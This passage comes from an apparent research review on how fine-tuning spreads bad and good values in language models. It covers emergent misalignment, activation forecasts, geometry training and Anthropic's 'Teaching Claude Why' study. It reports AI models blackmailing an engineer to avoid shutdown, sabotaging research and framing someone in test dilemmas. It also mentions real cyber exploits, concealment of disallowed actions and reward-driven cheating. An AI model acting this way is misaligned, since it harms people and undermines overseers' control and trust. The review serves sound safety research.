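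Forecasts from activations could in principle cover untested domains. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* examines whether activations recorded before harmful training can predict which questions a model will later answer badly. The tests used two Qwen models, one trained on risky financial advice and the other on either that advice or insecure code. Some tests used 320 questions on harmful subjects, and another used 1,414 questions that ordinary users might ask.

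The experimenters projected each question's activation from before fine-tuning onto 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression on the squares of these projections to predict how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. On held-out questions, the regression explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in the alignment scores. When they shuffled the scores among the questions, the regression could no longer predict them.

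The activations contain useful information, but the regression does not yet let a developer predict the effects of training in advance. It was fitted to scores from a model that had already gone through the harmful training, so a developer would have to train the model and score its answers to some questions before predicting the rest. Part of the regression's success could also come from the topics of the questions, which are easy to read from activations. Financial training may affect answers to questions about money more than other answers.

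Li and colleagues' measure of distance from the training prompts comes closer to a true forecast, because it uses no scores from after training. It ranks questions by how malicious the answers are likely to be but cannot estimate the absolute level of malice. Extrapolation can estimate that level but needs earlier runs in the same domains. The two methods might work together. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted lines for 18 pairs of domains, and a researcher could check whether the overlap between two domains before training predicts the slope of their line. If it did, a developer could estimate the slope for an untested pair.

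Another result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* supports part of the geometric argument. The paper measured how much of each test question's original activation lay in the subspace where the training prompts varied most. Questions with more overlap later shifted more like the training prompts did. At layer 32 of 64, the overlap explained 84 per cent of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3 per cent for random subspaces.

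This is what the argument predicts if training moves a model along structure it already has. But the result depends on which layer and which tokens the experimenters used. At the last layer, the overlap explained only 26 per cent, and at layer 32 it explained 25 per cent when they averaged activations over the whole question instead of using the last token. They also predicted changes in activations here, not behaviour, and a large shift in activations may have little effect on what a model writes.

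### Training the geometry itself

If a model's measurable geometry determined its behaviour, improving the geometry should improve the behaviour. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) tested this with questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama 3.1 8B answers them by ordinary addition. It treats June as 6, adds 4 and converts 10 into October. It represents the numbers on several circles, each repeating at a different interval. On the circle that repeats every ten, 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so the position gives the last digit.

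These circles are blurred in the original model, which answered 36.3 per cent of the 1,074 questions correctly. It was always right when the sum was 12 or less but got worse as the sums grew. The researchers trained one copy of the model on correct answers, which raised its accuracy to 71.9 per cent. They trained another copy only to place numbers at evenly spaced points on the circles. This copy never received a correct answer as a target, yet its accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent.

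Although these results are strong evidence that the geometry matters, most of the benefit of training on the circles came from changes to other parts of the activations. For each question, Todd and colleagues replaced the original model's positions on the circles with those from a trained copy and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent, no more than when they transplanted a random subspace of the same size. Transplanting the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement from training.

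The same pattern appeared when Llama had to predict line breaks. The original model missed the correct line width by an average of 13.5 characters. Training on correct line breaks cut this to 4.6, and training on the geometry of the character count cut it to 7.3. Transplanting the improved geometry from either trained copy cut it only to 12.9.

The character counts lie along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. An ideal helix accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the copy trained on geometry and 73 per cent in the copy trained on line breaks. But the copy trained on geometry was less accurate, so a forecast based on fit to the helix would have ranked the two copies in the wrong order. Removing the three main dimensions of the character count sharply increased the model's errors, so the model still depends on this part of its activations.

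These results seem to conflict with Yang and Park's experiment, in which adding the true coordinates of cities greatly improved a model's answers about angles. But Yang and Park supplied the coordinates throughout training, so the other layers could learn to use them, while Todd and colleagues transplanted better geometry into a model whose later layers had not adapted to it. Together, the experiments suggest that behaviour depends on both the shape of a representation and how well it fits the layers that use it.

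Month arithmetic has correct answers and a known ideal geometry, but nobody knows the ideal arrangement of honesty, kindness and fairness. If the best understood part of a model's geometry misses most of what training changes in simple arithmetic, a few cosine similarities between moral directions will probably miss a good deal of what value training changes.

### Teaching good values

Much of the evidence so far comes from training models to behave badly, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to make good behaviour spread. In 2025, Anthropic found that models sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas where they could use tools. In one, the model reads a company's emails, learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to shut it down, and can blackmail him to prevent this.

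Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations without tools. That training had been enough for models used mainly for conversation, but not for models that also act. The developers did not foresee how the model would behave in the new kind of situation and found out only by testing it.

The researchers tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

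| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of near-copies with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

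Thousands of examples of good behaviour in almost the same situation had a surprisingly small effect. The examples helped much more when the model explained its ethical obligations before declining to misbehave, instead of just continuing with its task.

The advice data differed far more from the tests. A user described a dilemma, such as one where breaking a rule would achieve a reasonable goal, and the model gave thoughtful advice but did not face the dilemma or act itself. Still, training on this data worked as well on the tests as training on 28 times as much data made from near-copies of the tests.

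The results differed on a broader automated audit, which covered kinds of misbehaviour outside the three tests. The model trained on advice did best overall, whereas training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour. A developer who looked only at the three tests would have considered the two models equally good. In Mukherjee and colleagues' terms, the models had the same rate in one domain but different rates in others. No single line could describe both, so changing the training data can change the line.

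Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows a similar pattern. It was trained on the near-copies, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the near-copies. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one because the two models differ in many other ways.

The quality of the advice mattered as well as its subject. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour in the tests rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. The users' questions were the same in both versions, so a forecast based only on the activations for those questions would have predicted the same result for both. Forecasts of value training therefore have to account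 for the answers.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in a test had a different name. The effect of the name fits the persona account better than an overlap between concepts, since changing a name does not change whether blackmail is wrong.

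The evidence is less clear on why the stories worked. Many of them showed a character setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) describes a related approach, in which teaching a model the content of its specification improved how it generalized from later alignment training.

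Other developers have also made good behaviour spread, but not with every model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to repeat an OpenAI experiment in which reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness led to broad improvements. They succeeded with OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in domains outside its training and became harder to corrupt with prompts that gave it a bad persona. The effects were much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their training data were not good enough to improve those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

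Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had engaged in notable unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. He also says that the company needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests could not rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, so these incidents are consistent with their results. The incidents alone do not show that good training failed to spread, because a model could also misbehave if some of its training rewarded the wrong thing.

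### Why good behaviour might spread less easily

Training on bad medical advice reliably made advice about DIY worse, but training on good behaviour in near-copies of a test barely improved behaviour on the test itself. One possible reason is that the model had little to learn from the good examples. In the readout calculation, the size of a training step depends on the error. A Claude model itself wrote the answers for the plain near-copies, and only those in which it behaved well were kept. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78 per cent of the tests, so these answers were probably close to what it would have written anyway. The answers with ethical reasoning differed more from its usual ones, so it had more to learn from them.

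The persona account suggests another reason. Suppose again that a malicious character slips a security flaw into its code half the time and a well-meaning one does so 1 per cent of the time. One flawed program multiplies the odds that the character is malicious by 50. One sound program only roughly halves those odds (0.5/0.99), so it takes about six sound programs to cancel the effect of one flawed one. Similarly, the fact that a model doesn't blackmail anyone provides little evidence about its character, because most characters wouldn't. An explanation of why blackmail would wrong the engineer provides more evidence, because an indifferent character would seldom write it.

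Both explanations fit the results for near-copies. The first also fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that a few dozen steps of training on good health advice could repair a misaligned model. That model often gave bad answers, so there were large errors for the good examples to correct. On this view, good behaviour spreads poorly mainly when a model already behaves well most of the time. Measuring change in percentage points adds to the effect, because a 2 per cent rate of bad answers can rise by 50 points but can't fall by more than 2.

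### Whether later training undoes good values

The benefits of good training can last through further training. When Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small Claude model more reinforcement learning, those first trained on the constitution kept their advantage. This was a mild test, because the further training was also meant to make the models harmless. It does not show what would happen if the later training rewarded bad behaviour or something unrelated. The researchers say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

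Even ordinary data can cause some misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports the results of fine-tuning models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. As expected, the answers with the most negative votes made the models broadly misaligned, but the answers with the most positive votes also did so to a lesser degree. Nobody had designed those answers to be harmful, so a developer who used them to teach a model chemistry would have no obvious reason to expect this.

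The circle of values that Abootorabi and colleagues found was also weaker after a Qwen model had learned to follow instructions. But a change in geometry alone does not show that the model has lost a value, just as better geometry alone did not improve the answers about months. A developer has to test the model's behaviour again to find out whether later training has undone a value.

### How a value can be both predictable and fragile

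The best evidence that the spread of trained values can be predicted is that very different models follow nearly the same lines. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models, one of which, Falcon Mamba, has a different basic design from the others, and used learning rates that ranged over six orders of magnitude. A pattern that holds across such differences is unlikely to be a coincidence. Developers can already use it to estimate one domain from measurements of another, to within about 10 points.

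Anthropic's most obvious remedy, training on near-copies of the test, nearly eliminated the misbehaviour the test measured but left other misbehaviour in place. This is the best argument that the spread of trained values is fragile. The training also made the test less informative, so the developers were less likely to notice what remained. Bad behaviour, by contrast, spread without careful design, from a few thousand examples of bad advice.

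These two cases are largely compatible because they concern different properties of a line. The more closely the results follow the line, the better a developer can predict the spread, while the line's slope and height determine how far the behaviour spreads. Sycophancy was the more predictable of the two behaviours Mukherjee and colleagues studied, and it also spread almost completely. Good training that always stayed narrow would be just as predictable, with a slope near zero. Knowing the line helps a developer decide whether to train on a dataset, but it does not reduce the spread.

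A line fitted to old models may not hold under new conditions. The results for OLMo show that the slope can change with the model, and those for early and late layers show that it can change with the part of the model that learns. In *Teaching Claude Why*, models trained on different kinds of data did about equally well on the tests but not on a broader audit, so the relation between two measures of behaviour can also change with the training data. Developers of new models often change all three at once, and they also add abilities, such as tool use, that create situations no earlier run has covered. Even a well-fitted line from last year's models is then only a first guess, which the developer needs to check with new tests that differ from the training data.
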